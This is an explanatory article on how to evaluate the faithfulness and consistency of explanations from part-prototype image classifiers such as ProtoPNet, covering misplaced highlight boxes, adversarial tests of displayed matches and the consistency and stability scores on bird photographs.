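# Measuring how well learned prototypes and components explain a model's decisions, and how readers' expectations affect the result

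## What prototypes and components are, and what there is to measure

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, why a machine learning model produced a given output. Most of these models are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long chains of arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the constants in this arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. A trained network contains millions of unlabeled weights, and reading them does not reveal the reasons for an output.

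One way to explain a model's decision is to break it into parts. For example, a bird classifier that answers "red-bellied woodpecker" can show the head in the photograph beside the head of a red-bellied woodpecker from its training images. Networks built to give such explanations learn prototypes, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that researchers usually display as patches of training images. A part-prototype network scores each class by how closely regions of a new image match the prototypes. Researchers also extract comparable parts from ordinary networks after training. A "component" is any learned part of a model to which people assign its own meaning.

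In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on part-prototype networks published in leading venues from 2019 onwards, 42 of them on images and the rest on text, sound, video and other data. They found no agreed way to judge whether the explanations are good. Part of the difficulty is that "this prototype explains the decision" combines several claims, and telling them apart requires knowing what the network calculates.

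### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018; published at NeurIPS in 2019) introduced ProtoPNet, the first part-prototype network. Its main test was on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. The network was trained using only species labels, with no annotations marking heads or wings.

The image, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, goes through a convolutional network, a stack of layers that apply the same small filters at every position. The network outputs a feature map, a 7 by 7 grid with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. The grid keeps the rough layout of the image, so the vector at the upper right represents the upper right of the image. Researchers call the space of these vectors the latent space.

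ProtoPNet holds ten prototypes per species, so 2,000 for the birds, each a vector of the same length as those in the grid. For every position and every prototype it computes the squared distance d² between the two vectors and converts it into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score rises steeply as the vectors get closer. Ignoring ε, a similarity of 1.0 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.58, and a similarity of 3.0 to about 0.05. Each prototype has 49 scores, one per position, and this grid is its activation map.

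The network then keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, so each prototype contributes one number per image. As a result, the network cannot count how many times a feature appears, and two matching wings contribute no more than one. Elhadri and colleagues list this among the limits of the design.

In the last step, the model computes each class's score by multiplying its similarity to every prototype by that class's weight for the prototype and adding up the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. In the first stage of training, Chen and colleagues fix the weights at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for those of other classes, so similarity to a sparrow prototype raises the sparrow score and lowers the woodpecker score.

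A small example with two classes and two prototypes each shows what the sum can do.

| Class | Similarity to its own prototypes | Own sum | Deduction for the other class | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 and 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 | 1.75 |
| B | 2.5 and 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.00 | 2.50 |

B wins, with a softmax probability of about 68%. The closest single match in the image belongs to A, but A's other match is poor, and B's two decent matches together score higher.

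A final training stage re-optimises the last layer and pushes the other-class weights from −0.5 towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the model to rely less on reasoning of the form "this is a woodpecker because it is not a sparrow". If those weights were exactly zero, A would score 4.0 and B 4.5 in the example, so B would still win. Elhadri and colleagues describe the layer's weights as positive only, but the original design does not enforce this. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, report that the final stage even leaves some weights between a class and its own prototypes negative. A strong match with such a prototype lowers the score of the class it is supposed to illustrate, and the picture does not show this.

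The pictures come from a step called projection. During the first training stage, the loss pulls at least one vector of each training image towards a prototype of the right class and keeps the image's vectors away from prototypes of the wrong classes. The resulting prototypes are points in latent space with no image attached. Chen and colleagues therefore replace each prototype with the nearest vector from any position in any training image of its class. Each prototype then exactly equals the vector of one patch in one training image.

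Projection moves the prototypes, so it could change the model's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that it does not if the prototypes move only a little, the other-class weights are zero, and the winning class leads the runner-up by at least 2m·log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, bounds the movement. With ten prototypes per class, the required lead is at least nearly 14 points for any δ, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions. For comparison, in their own example of a strong match, the head of a test woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototypical woodpecker head, and the wing scores 4.392.

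To display a prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge its activation map from 7 by 7 to the size of the training photograph, then crop the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel at or above the 95th percentile of the enlarged map. This rectangle is used only for display and plays no part in classification.

The design sacrifices little accuracy. ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped bird photographs ranged from about 3 points better to 3.5 points worse than that of the same convolutional networks without a prototype layer.

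### Neurons, topics and sparse features

Researchers similarly interpret parts that nobody designed to be read. A neuron is a single unit of a network that outputs one number per input (or per position of an input). People label it by looking at the images or sentences that produce its highest outputs. A topic model sorts a collection of documents by finding topics, which are probability distributions over words. A reader sees the ten or so most probable words in a topic and gives it a name such as "elections". A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild another network's activations from only a few active parts at a time. Each part corresponds to a direction in those activations, and researchers label these directions, called sparse autoencoder features, much as they label neurons.

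These methods all follow the same steps. A model learns a numerical object, researchers display the cases where it is strongest, and a person names what those cases have in common. Researchers have tried to measure how well a label fits its component for almost as long as people have been labeling components this way. One measure is how much the image regions where a neuron is most active overlap with regions that people have marked as "lamp" or "grass".

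Prototypes and components differ in how directly they affect the output. A ProtoPNet prototype enters the final sum directly, with a weight anyone can look up. A neuron in the middle of a large network affects the output only through the layers after it, and a topic may not feed into any decision. Chen and colleagues argue that the patches that most excite a filter in an ordinary network could also be called prototypes, but explanations built on them are not always faithful to the decision because such prototypes take no part in the computation.

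### What "this prototype explains the decision" asserts

Saying this implies that the displayed match is what the model responded to, that the prototype has one meaning, that it influenced the output, and that a person looking at it interprets it correctly. Any one of these can be false while the others are true.

A displayed match shows the viewer a rectangle of pixels, but the network responded to a vector. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) points out that two patches with similar latent vectors need not share any feature that a person would recognise. Even when the location is right, the match doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture produced the score. The vector may also carry information from outside the rectangle. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports that part- and prototype-based vision transformers, a newer type of image network, lose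 most of their accuracy when they have to encode the explained regions in isolation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that those regions were the evidence for the decisions.

A prototype can lack a single meaning even when it matches exactly where the picture shows. For example, it may land on the head in one photograph of a species and on the belly in another. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a consistency score, the share of prototypes that fall on the same annotated part across images of their class. Recent work such as *OPAL* (2026) still reports this score.

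The size of a prototype's contribution in a ProtoPNet doesn't show whether the prototype changed the outcome, though influence looks like the safest of the four to measure because the contributions can be added up. In the worked example, A's prototype with the score of 3.0 contributed more than any other, but A lost. B's weaker match, with a score of 2.0, did change the outcome, since setting it to zero makes A win by 2.75 to 0.5. A display that showed only the closest match in the image would explain a decision for B with a picture of A. Showing only B's best match would leave out the weaker one, which B also needed to win.

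We can also measure how people interpret prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce prototypes from a network that sorts neighbourhoods by house price. The patches are so large that each holds several things at once, and a viewer cannot tell which of them drives the decision. They note the risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes, which would lead viewers to find in the patch whatever feature of the neighbourhood they expect to matter. Few researchers have tested whether readers interpret such pictures correctly. *Keeping Parts Honest* cites a count in which fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people.

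### Faithfulness, plausibility, simulatability and mental models

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, regardless of what the model computed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that papers on language models repeatedly confused the two, and that this was dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may leave the judge worse off than no explanation.

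An explanation can describe a model accurately but seem implausible to people, or seem plausible but describe the model wrongly. Elhadri and colleagues show an example from skin-lesion images in which a part-prototype network learned a prototype for coloured patches that occur only in photographs of benign lesions. That explanation is absurd as dermatology, but it may describe the model correctly, and a hospital would want to know about it before using the model. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will produce sentences people like, but those sentences may not describe the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those of human annotators. This measure does not test whether the highlights reflect how the model made its decision.

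Chen and colleagues claim that ProtoPNet's explanations are faithful because the network uses them during classification, whereas other methods fit explanations afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg reject this kind of argument in general, holding that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same tests as any other. Both are partly right about ProtoPNet. Its design does establish that it classifies by summing weighted similarities to prototype vectors. But readers are shown patches in place of those vectors, and the design doesn't establish that the patches represent the vectors faithfully.

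Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so it will depart from the model on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that finding one such input proves little, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or over a given range of inputs.

Researchers cannot directly measure how faithful an explanation is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they use proxies instead, which rest on different assumptions and can give results that differ from task to task and model to model. Jacovi and Goldberg found that most tests rest on three assumptions. The first is that models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. The second is that similar inputs that get similar decisions get them for similar reasons. The third is that some parts of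 the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. None of these is obviously true. For example, Elhadri and colleagues report that retraining a part-prototype network produces noticeably different prototypes. If two such runs made the same prediction on every image, their differing explanations would count as unfaithful under the first assumption, even though the two networks might have reached those predictions through different prototypes.

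Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output, and researchers use it as a measure of understanding. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested it in two forms in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, people study examples with explanations and then predict the model's output on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and the explanation, and then predict the output when the input changes. In both forms, people have to predict the model's answer even when it is wrong. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced correct and incorrect model predictions in the forward test, so that participants couldn't score well just by giving the true label.

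How much people like an explanation seems to have little to do with how much it helps them. In the same study, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system had answered as it did. Moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on income records. Hase and Bansal caution that these results do not rule out a link, but the study provides no evidence that people's ratings of how good prototypes look reflect their understanding.

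Success at a task doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresented the model's reasoning. The highlights would also improve scores on a simulation test, in which participants predict the model's output. In a task with two classes, a participant who knows the true answer and sees highlighted punctuation can infer that the model chose the other class.

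A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system reaches its outputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) represents it as a function that maps each new input to the output the person expects from the model, or to a blank if the person cannot tell. On this definition, simulatability is a score for the person's predictions, not for the reasons behind them. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) cite experiments on simulated industrial control in which operators performed well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of the process. They advise using more than one method to find out what people believe, such as asking for a prediction with a confidence rating and an explanation in the person's own words.

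According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), people often form their picture of a system by generalizing from a few examples, without noticing that they do so. Hoffman and colleagues add that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that an explanation can reinforce a faulty mental model. Readers may also assume that the model decides as they would, which is called belief projection.

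### Why a few good pictures settle none of this

For some years, the usual evidence that part-prototype networks were interpretable was a figure with a handful of matches. Huang and colleagues complain that existing networks had shown their interpretability "with only a few visualization examples". In the main text of the original paper, for example, Chen and colleagues display the closest image patches for three prototypes (albatross heads, the yellow wing stripes of a warbler, and the feet of a gull) and say that a prototype's nearest patches generally share one concept. That may be true, but three prototypes out of 2,000 are too few to establish it.

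Hand-picked examples can hide how few prototypes keep a single meaning. If only one prototype in ten did, a network with 2,000 would still have 200 good ones, more than enough to fill a paper's figures. A researcher could always pick three good ones by hand, even though three drawn at random would all be good only about once in a thousand draws. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns that visual inspection leads to cherry-picking "intentionally or unintentionally", since researchers remember and print the cases that strike them as clear.

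Random sampling would fix that problem but not the others. A matched pair of patches shows where similarity peaked in two photographs. It does not show which property produced the similarity, and it gives no information about photographs outside the figure. Figures also usually omit the prototype's weight and the other classes' scores, so readers can't tell whether the match affected the result. A caption such as "the head matches the head" also gives readers an interpretation before they can form their own.

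Images synthesised to excite a single unit have a worse record. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, many are uninterpretable, and they give people no better insight into what activates the unit than ordinary data samples do. The survey adds that an adversary can make these images misleading while the model predicts as well as before.

The underlying problem is that pictures of this kind are hard to prove wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses the complaint that heatmaps and component visualisations often help build intuitions but make no claim that an experiment could refute. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that a check must be able to refute an explanation, or it would pass almost any explanation. One simple check it cites is to replace a network's trained weights with random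 ones and rerun the explanation method. If the output looks the same as before, it did not reflect what the model had learned.

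## Checking that the displayed match reflects the model's computation

When a part-prototype network explains a decision, it shows two boxes, one on the training image that supplied the prototype and one on the new image. Most viewers will assume that the pixels in the new image's box produced the similarity score, and that they did so because they look like the prototype. Researchers have tested both assumptions and found that either can be wrong.

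### From a 7 by 7 grid to a box

ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 activation map is enlarged to the size of the image, so each cell covers about 32 by 32 pixels. Bicubic interpolation draws smooth curves between neighbouring values, which hides the boundaries between cells. The box encloses the highest 5% of the enlarged map, about 2,500 pixels. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) object that the smoothing leads non-experts to believe the method estimated every pixel's contribution.

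The procedure assumes that a cell at the upper right of the grid describes only the upper right of the image. But each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring values from the layer below, so after many layers a single cell can depend on a large part of the image. The pixels that can affect a cell make up its receptive field. According to Carmichael and colleagues, most of the convolutional networks in earlier part-prototype work have an average receptive field of 100% of the image at the layer used for the comparison, and the lowest average is about 70%. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, note that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it.

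The highlighted area can even land on the wrong side of the image. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Keep the Faith* with a network small enough to work through by hand. The image is 3 by 3 pixels, all zero except for a 1 in the top left corner. Both layers of the network use a filter that shifts every value one position down and to the right, so the first layer moves the 1 to the centre. The second layer also keeps only every other position, which leaves a 2 by 2 grid with the 1 at the bottom right. Enlarging this grid highlights the bottom right of the image, although only the top left pixel had any effect. A trained network is unlikely to shift everything in one direction, so the proof rules out a general guarantee that the highlighted area is in the right place but doesn't show how often it is wrong.

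Drawing a rectangle introduces another error when two distant cells score almost equally, because the top 5% splits between them and the rectangle covers everything in between. If the cells are in opposite corners, it covers nearly the whole image. The cut-off is also relative to the image, so a rectangle appears even when no region resembles the prototype much. ProtoTree, a later network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, avoids the stretching by keeping only the best cell before enlarging, but it makes the same assumption about location.

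A receptive field is the set of pixels that could affect the score. Even when it covers 100% of the image, a trained network may give most of those pixels almost no weight, so measuring how much they matter requires an experiment.

### Changing the pixels outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tried to lower a prototype's similarity score by changing only the pixels outside its box. If the box held all the evidence for the match, these changes would not affect the score. For each test photograph in CUB-200-2011, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew its box around the top 10% of the enlarged map, whereas ProtoPNet originally used the top 5%. They then altered the pixels outside the box using projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts pixel values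 in the direction that most lowers the similarity while keeping the total change under a limit. They used 40 steps of at most 0.01 each, with a total limit of 0.4.

They define the spatial misalignment of an explanation as the largest change in the activation map that any alteration outside the highlighted region can produce:

Δ = max ‖s(x) − s(x̄)‖

Here s(x) is the prototype's activation map for image x, and the maximum runs over every version x̄ that differs from x only outside the region. Nobody can try every alteration, so the benchmark uses the one that the search finds, and its results may understate the problem. It averages these measures over the test images:

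- Location change = 1 − (area common to the old and new boxes ÷ area that either box covers)
- Activation change = (old similarity − new similarity) ÷ old similarity
- Rank change = how many more wrong-class prototypes outscore this one after the alteration than before

ProtoPNet's similarity score fell by 23.7% on average, although nothing in the box had changed. About 13 more wrong-class prototypes overtook the original best match, and classification accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. The boxes moved less, with an average location change of 24%, which means that two boxes of equal size would still share about 86% of their area. Because the alterations were a deliberate attack, these figures show how much the pixels outside the box can matter, but not how much they do in an ordinary photograph.

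The receptive field seems to be part of the cause. When Sacha and colleagues replaced ResNet-34, the convolutional network inside ProtoPNet, with VGG16, the loss of similarity was only 7.0%. They attributed the smaller loss to VGG's narrower receptive field.

They also tried to fix the problem by changing how the networks are trained. During training, each image passes through the network a second time with everything outside one prototype's active region blacked out, and a penalty grows with the difference between the two activation maps. Another technique covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. The table compares four part-prototype networks before and after the best version of this training.

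| Network | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy on altered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 → 8.5 | 23.7 → 1.7 | 13.5 → 1.6 | 68.2 → 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 → 9.0 | 3.4 → 0.1 | 2.9 → 0.4 | 75.8 → 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 → 30.0 | 11.2 → 8.4 | 4.5 → 4.1 | 76.0 → 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 → 20.7 | 6.5 → 1.7 | 12.7 → 6.2 | 70.4 → 78.0 |

ProtoPNet improves a great deal without losing accuracy on unaltered images (76.4% before and 76.5% after), while ProtoPool barely changes. TesNet did well from the start. Removing the special terms in its training loss made little difference, so Sacha and colleagues suspect that it did well because of its similarity function, which projects image vectors onto the prototypes instead of measuring distances.

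### Deleting the highlighted pixels

An attack on the outside of the box leaves open whether the pixels that the display highlights are the right ones. Xu-Darme and colleagues ranked an image's pixels by how strongly the display highlighted them, painted the top a% black, and measured the similarity again at the same grid position:

τ(a) = similarity after deletion ÷ similarity before deletion

A ratio near 1 means the deleted pixels contributed little to the similarity, and a ratio near 0 means the similarity depended on them. Xu-Darme and colleagues averaged the ratio over deletions of 0 to 2% of the image, or up to about 1,000 pixels.

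They compared the enlarged map with two methods that trace the score back through the network to the pixels. SmoothGrads averages, over several noisy copies of the image, how much a small change in each pixel would change the score. Prototype relevance propagation (PRP) passes the score backwards layer by layer and divides it among the inputs at each step. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, a shorter version of the study, added a control that ranks pixels at random. These are the average ratios for patches of test images, where lower is better:

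| Network and images | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

For ProtoTree, deleting the pixels with the highest values in the enlarged map did barely more damage than deleting random ones. ProtoPNet's maps were much better than random on birds, but Xu-Darme and colleagues had cropped those photographs to the bird, which left less background to highlight by mistake.

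A misplaced highlight can make a sound model look biased. In a second test, Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as irrelevant if less than 5% of it overlapped the outline of the bird. When they located patches with the enlarged map, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test images were irrelevant, compared with 0.5% of each when they used PRP. A reader of the enlarged map could have concluded that the network recognised many birds by the branches they sat on. A misplaced highlight can also hide a real bias, and the paper cites earlier work in which ProtoPNet's display hid a network's reliance on an artefact.

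The deletion test also suggests that the region a prototype depends on can be small. With ResNet-50 and PRP, deleting less than 2% of the image removed over 80% of the similarity for ProtoPNet's prototypes. ProtoTree needed about 7%. However, the test doesn't show that the rest of the image is irrelevant, because blacking out a bird's head can destroy a match even if the score also depends on the background. The results are therefore compatible with receptive fields of 100%.

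Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, object to deletion tests in general. An image with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the deleted pixels carried evidence. Xu-Darme and colleagues stopped at 2% to limit this effect. Their random control also helps because it deletes the same number of pixels, although scattered black dots may disturb a network differently from a solid black patch.

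Wolf and colleagues replace the enlarged map with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that pixel joins a set S of other pixels, with a neutral value filling in for the absent ones. For n pixels:

ψᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out pixel i, and f is the prototype's distance from the image. The values add up to the difference between the score for the full image and the score for a blank one, so they account for the whole score, unlike the enlarged map. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so Wolf and colleagues use an approximation. Their maps outperform ProtoPNet's by a factor of more than 1,000 on a test that alters pixels in order of importance. However, the method drops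 the logarithm from ProtoPNet's similarity formula and so explains a slightly different classifier. It also relies on images with missing pixels, so it is open to Turbé and colleagues' objection.

### Right location, wrong kind of similarity

Even a correctly placed box misleads viewers if the network measures similarity differently from how people see it. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that people can interpret a ProtoPNet only if it scores two patches as similar exactly when a person finds them similar. Using ProtoPNets trained on birds, they designed one experiment to show that patches with similar scores can look different to people, and another to show that patches that look alike can score as dissimilar. They judged visual similarity themselves instead of collecting ratings from viewers.

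The head-on-stomach experiment tests whether patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people. Hoffmann and colleagues started with a correctly classified photograph of a bird in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. They then used 40 steps of projected gradient descent to find noise that maximised the prototype's average similarity over positions on the stomach minus its average over positions on the head. No pixel value could change by more than 8/255 of its full range, which is too little for a person to notice. In one example, the network then matched the head prototype to the stomach with a higher score than it had given the real head, and it still named the right species.

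To see how often such attacks work, they tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes to another position in each of 200 correctly classified test images. They counted an image as a success if at least one prototype moved, which is easier than moving one chosen prototype. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of images with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. In these cases, the box correctly marks where the similarity peaked, but the first direction of the equivalence does not hold because patches can score as highly similar without looking alike.

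The JPEG experiment tests the other direction, whether patches that look similar to people also get similar scores. JPEG compression discards detail and leaves faint artefacts. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random, compressed their images to 20% quality, and trained ProtoPNets on the mixture of compressed and uncompressed images. Such a mixture can arise by accident when a dataset combines several sources. They then took compressed test images that the network classified correctly, recorded the score of the best-matching prototype, and replaced the images with the uncompressed originals. The two versions look almost the same to a person, but the score dropped sharply in the examples they show.

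The accuracy figures are more informative because they cover the whole test set. The ResNet-18 version scored 80.2% when the test images had the same compression pattern as the training images, and 44.8% on the original test set. The other 100 species' images are identical in both sets, so accuracy on the compressed species must have dropped by about 70 points. The network was relying on the compression artefacts to recognise those species, but the explanations did not reveal this because they would have shown a viewer one bird's head beside another.

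Both problems have partial remedies. Adversarial training, which adds noise designed to fool the model to the training images, cut the success rate of the head-on-stomach attack to 34.0% for ResNet-18 and 27.0% for ResNet-34, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images by about 20 points. Compressing half of all training images, chosen at random regardless of species, made the similarity scores much less erratic and lowered accuracy on the original test set by at most 1.9 points. Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general. They worry more about medical images than about bird images, because people are less able to notice an absurd match in a medical image.

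### What later designs fix

Most later designs try to locate the evidence more accurately. Carmichael and colleagues built PixPNet, which takes its features from an earlier layer with a smaller receptive field. It displays the exact receptive field of the best-matching cell instead of an enlarged activation map, so no pixel outside the displayed region can affect that cell's score.

A test of the two ways of mapping scores to pixels started from an image of random noise and restored the real pixels in the order each map ranked them. With a small receptive field of 9.7%, the similarity returned to its original value after 13.0% of the pixels were restored in the new map's order, compared with 84.1% in the enlarged map's order.

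The guarantee reduces accuracy somewhat. PixPNet reached 75.3% on uncropped bird photographs with a receptive field of 9.7%, 79.8% with 52.5%, and 81.8% with 100%. A region that covers half the photograph correctly shows where the evidence could be, but it is too large to pick out a part of the bird. The design also doesn't show which pixels within the region mattered.

*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) cuts the image up before the network processes it. A segmentation model outlines objects and parts in the image, and the network processes a rectangular crop around each one separately. A prototype's similarity to one crop therefore can't depend on pixels outside it, although those pixels can still affect where the segmentation model draws its outlines. The best version classified 73.0% of birds correctly, compared with 68.6% for a ProtoPNet with similar, untuned training.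 But the outlines vary from photograph to photograph, and only about 6% of ProtoMask's prototypes consistently matched one body part, compared with 47% for ProtoPNet.

Turbé and colleagues built ProtoFM by adding only about one million trainable parameters to a frozen visual foundation model, a large network already trained on vast numbers of images. They argue that foundation models trained to describe individual patches keep information local, as the models' success at outlining objects suggests. This is a reason to expect better-placed evidence, but it doesn't guarantee it, because many of these models are vision transformers, in which every patch can exchange information with every other. The accuracy losses that *Keeping Parts Honest* reports for part-based transformers suggest that this exchange matters.

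None of these changes guarantees that similarity means visual likeness. JPEG artefacts are as present in a small crop as in the whole photograph.

### A check to run before relying on the boxes

Anyone who plans to use such explanations can adapt the procedure of Sacha and colleagues to their own model and images:

1. Draw a random sample of test images and find the prototypes that the explanation would display for each, with the boxes exactly as users will see them.
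2. Keep every pixel inside the box and alter the rest. Start with mild changes, such as blurring the surroundings or swapping in another background, and then run projected gradient descent to search for the most damaging change.
3. Record the similarity before and after, both at the original grid position and at the new highest-scoring position, along with the predicted class.
4. Repeat the test the other way round, altering the inside of the box and keeping the surroundings.

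If the similarity drops from 4.0 to 3.0 while the box stays intact, the activation change is 25%, slightly worse than the average for an unmodified ProtoPNet under attack. A large change under mild alterations is the most serious result, because ordinary photographs also differ in their backgrounds. If mild alterations change the score little, that alone is weak evidence that the box is complete, since the search may still find a harmful change. The reverse test alters the inside of the box to catch prototypes that barely respond to anything. If that doesn't lower the score either, we can't infer from the stable score which part of the image the prototype relies on.

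Reporting the squared distance as well as the similarity helps, because ProtoPNet's logarithm magnifies changes near a perfect match. Increasing the squared distance from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the similarity by about 21%, while increasing it from 1.00 to 1.05 lowers the similarity by only 3.5%. Adding noise to the whole image, as the stability score does, can't replace this check, because it changes the box along with its surroundings.

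## Scoring whether a prototype keeps one meaning

If a prototype matches the head in one photograph and the belly in the next, a reader who has named it "head" will misread the second photograph. Huang and colleagues' consistency score measures how many prototypes stay on the same body part across photographs. Their stability score measures whether a prototype stays on the same part when noise is added to a photograph.

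Both scores need a dataset in which people have marked the parts. Each photograph in CUB-200-2011 has a point marking every visible part from a list of 15: back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, nape, tail, throat, and the left and right eyes, legs and wings.

### The consistency score

For each prototype and test image, Huang and colleagues enlarge the activation map to the size of the image, find its highest point, and centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels there. They then make a vector o with one entry per part. An entry is 1 if the part's point lies inside the box and 0 otherwise. A box on the head might give 1 for the beak, crown, forehead and left eye, and 0 for every other part.

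They average these vectors over the test images of the prototype's own species. Since a photograph rarely shows every part, Huang and colleagues average each part only over the images that show it:

aᵢ = Σ oᵢ(x) ÷ Σ uᵢ(x)

Both sums run over the test images x of the species, and uᵢ(x) is 1 if part i is visible in x and 0 otherwise. A prototype counts as consistent if its best part reaches an average of at least 0.8. For a network with M prototypes:

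consistency score = (1 ÷ M) × Σⱼ 1{ maxᵢ aᵢ(prototype j) ≥ 0.8 }

The term 1{ } equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of prototypes that meet the condition.

Suppose a species has 30 test images, which is about the usual number, and all of them show the breast. If the breast lies inside the box in 25 images, its average is 0.83 and the prototype passes. If it lies inside the box in 23, the average is 0.77 and the prototype fails unless another part's average is high enough. A prototype that fails this way counts the same in the final score as one whose box contained the breast in only 3 images.

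With so few images, chance can affect whether a prototype near the threshold passes. If the breast falls inside the box with probability 0.7 in each photograph, independently of the others, the prototype passes about 16% of the time. At a probability of 0.8, it passes only about 61% of the time. These errors partly cancel out over 2,000 prototypes, but the result for any single prototype is uncertain.

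ProtoTree and ProtoPool share prototypes between species, so a prototype has no single species over which to average its score. Huang and colleagues instead score each ProtoTree prototype on the 30 images that activate it most, and each ProtoPool prototype on the species to which the network assigns it most strongly. These two networks' scores are therefore not strictly comparable with those of the other networks.

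### The stability score

To compute stability, Huang and colleagues add random noise ξ to each test image, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. They then find the box again and check whether it contains exactly the same parts as before:

stability score = (1 ÷ M) × Σⱼ [ images with o(x) = o(x + ξ) ÷ all test images of the species ]

There is no pass mark here. A prototype whose box keeps the same parts in 18 of 30 images contributes 0.6 to the average.

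The result depends on the kind of noise. With the convolutional network ResNet-34, ProtoPNet's stability is 53.8% under random noise but 26.2% under adversarial noise, which an algorithm designs to move the peak of the activation map. The stability of Huang and colleagues' own network falls from 72.1% to 60.8%. They also tried a version that ignores the parts and requires the old and new boxes to overlap by at least 80% of their combined area. For boxes of this size, that allows a sideways shift of only 8 pixels, and ProtoPNet's score drops to 35.1%. The ranking of the networks stays roughly the same in all three versions, so the score is more useful for comparing networks than for measuring how stable any one of them is.

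### The original bird benchmark

Huang and colleagues' benchmark, presented at the ICCV conference in 2023, covered their own network and five existing ones. They built each network on five backbones, the convolutional networks that produce the feature map: ResNet-34, ResNet-152, VGG19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161. They trained and tested on photographs cropped to the bird. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the five backbones, in percent.

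| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 | 77.9–83.3 |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 | 81.4–84.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5 |

On every backbone, fewer than a third of ProtoPNet's prototypes kept to one body part by this measure. ProtoPNet did no better on PartImageNet, a dataset of 158 classes with annotated parts, where its consistency ranged from 10.6 to 27.3.

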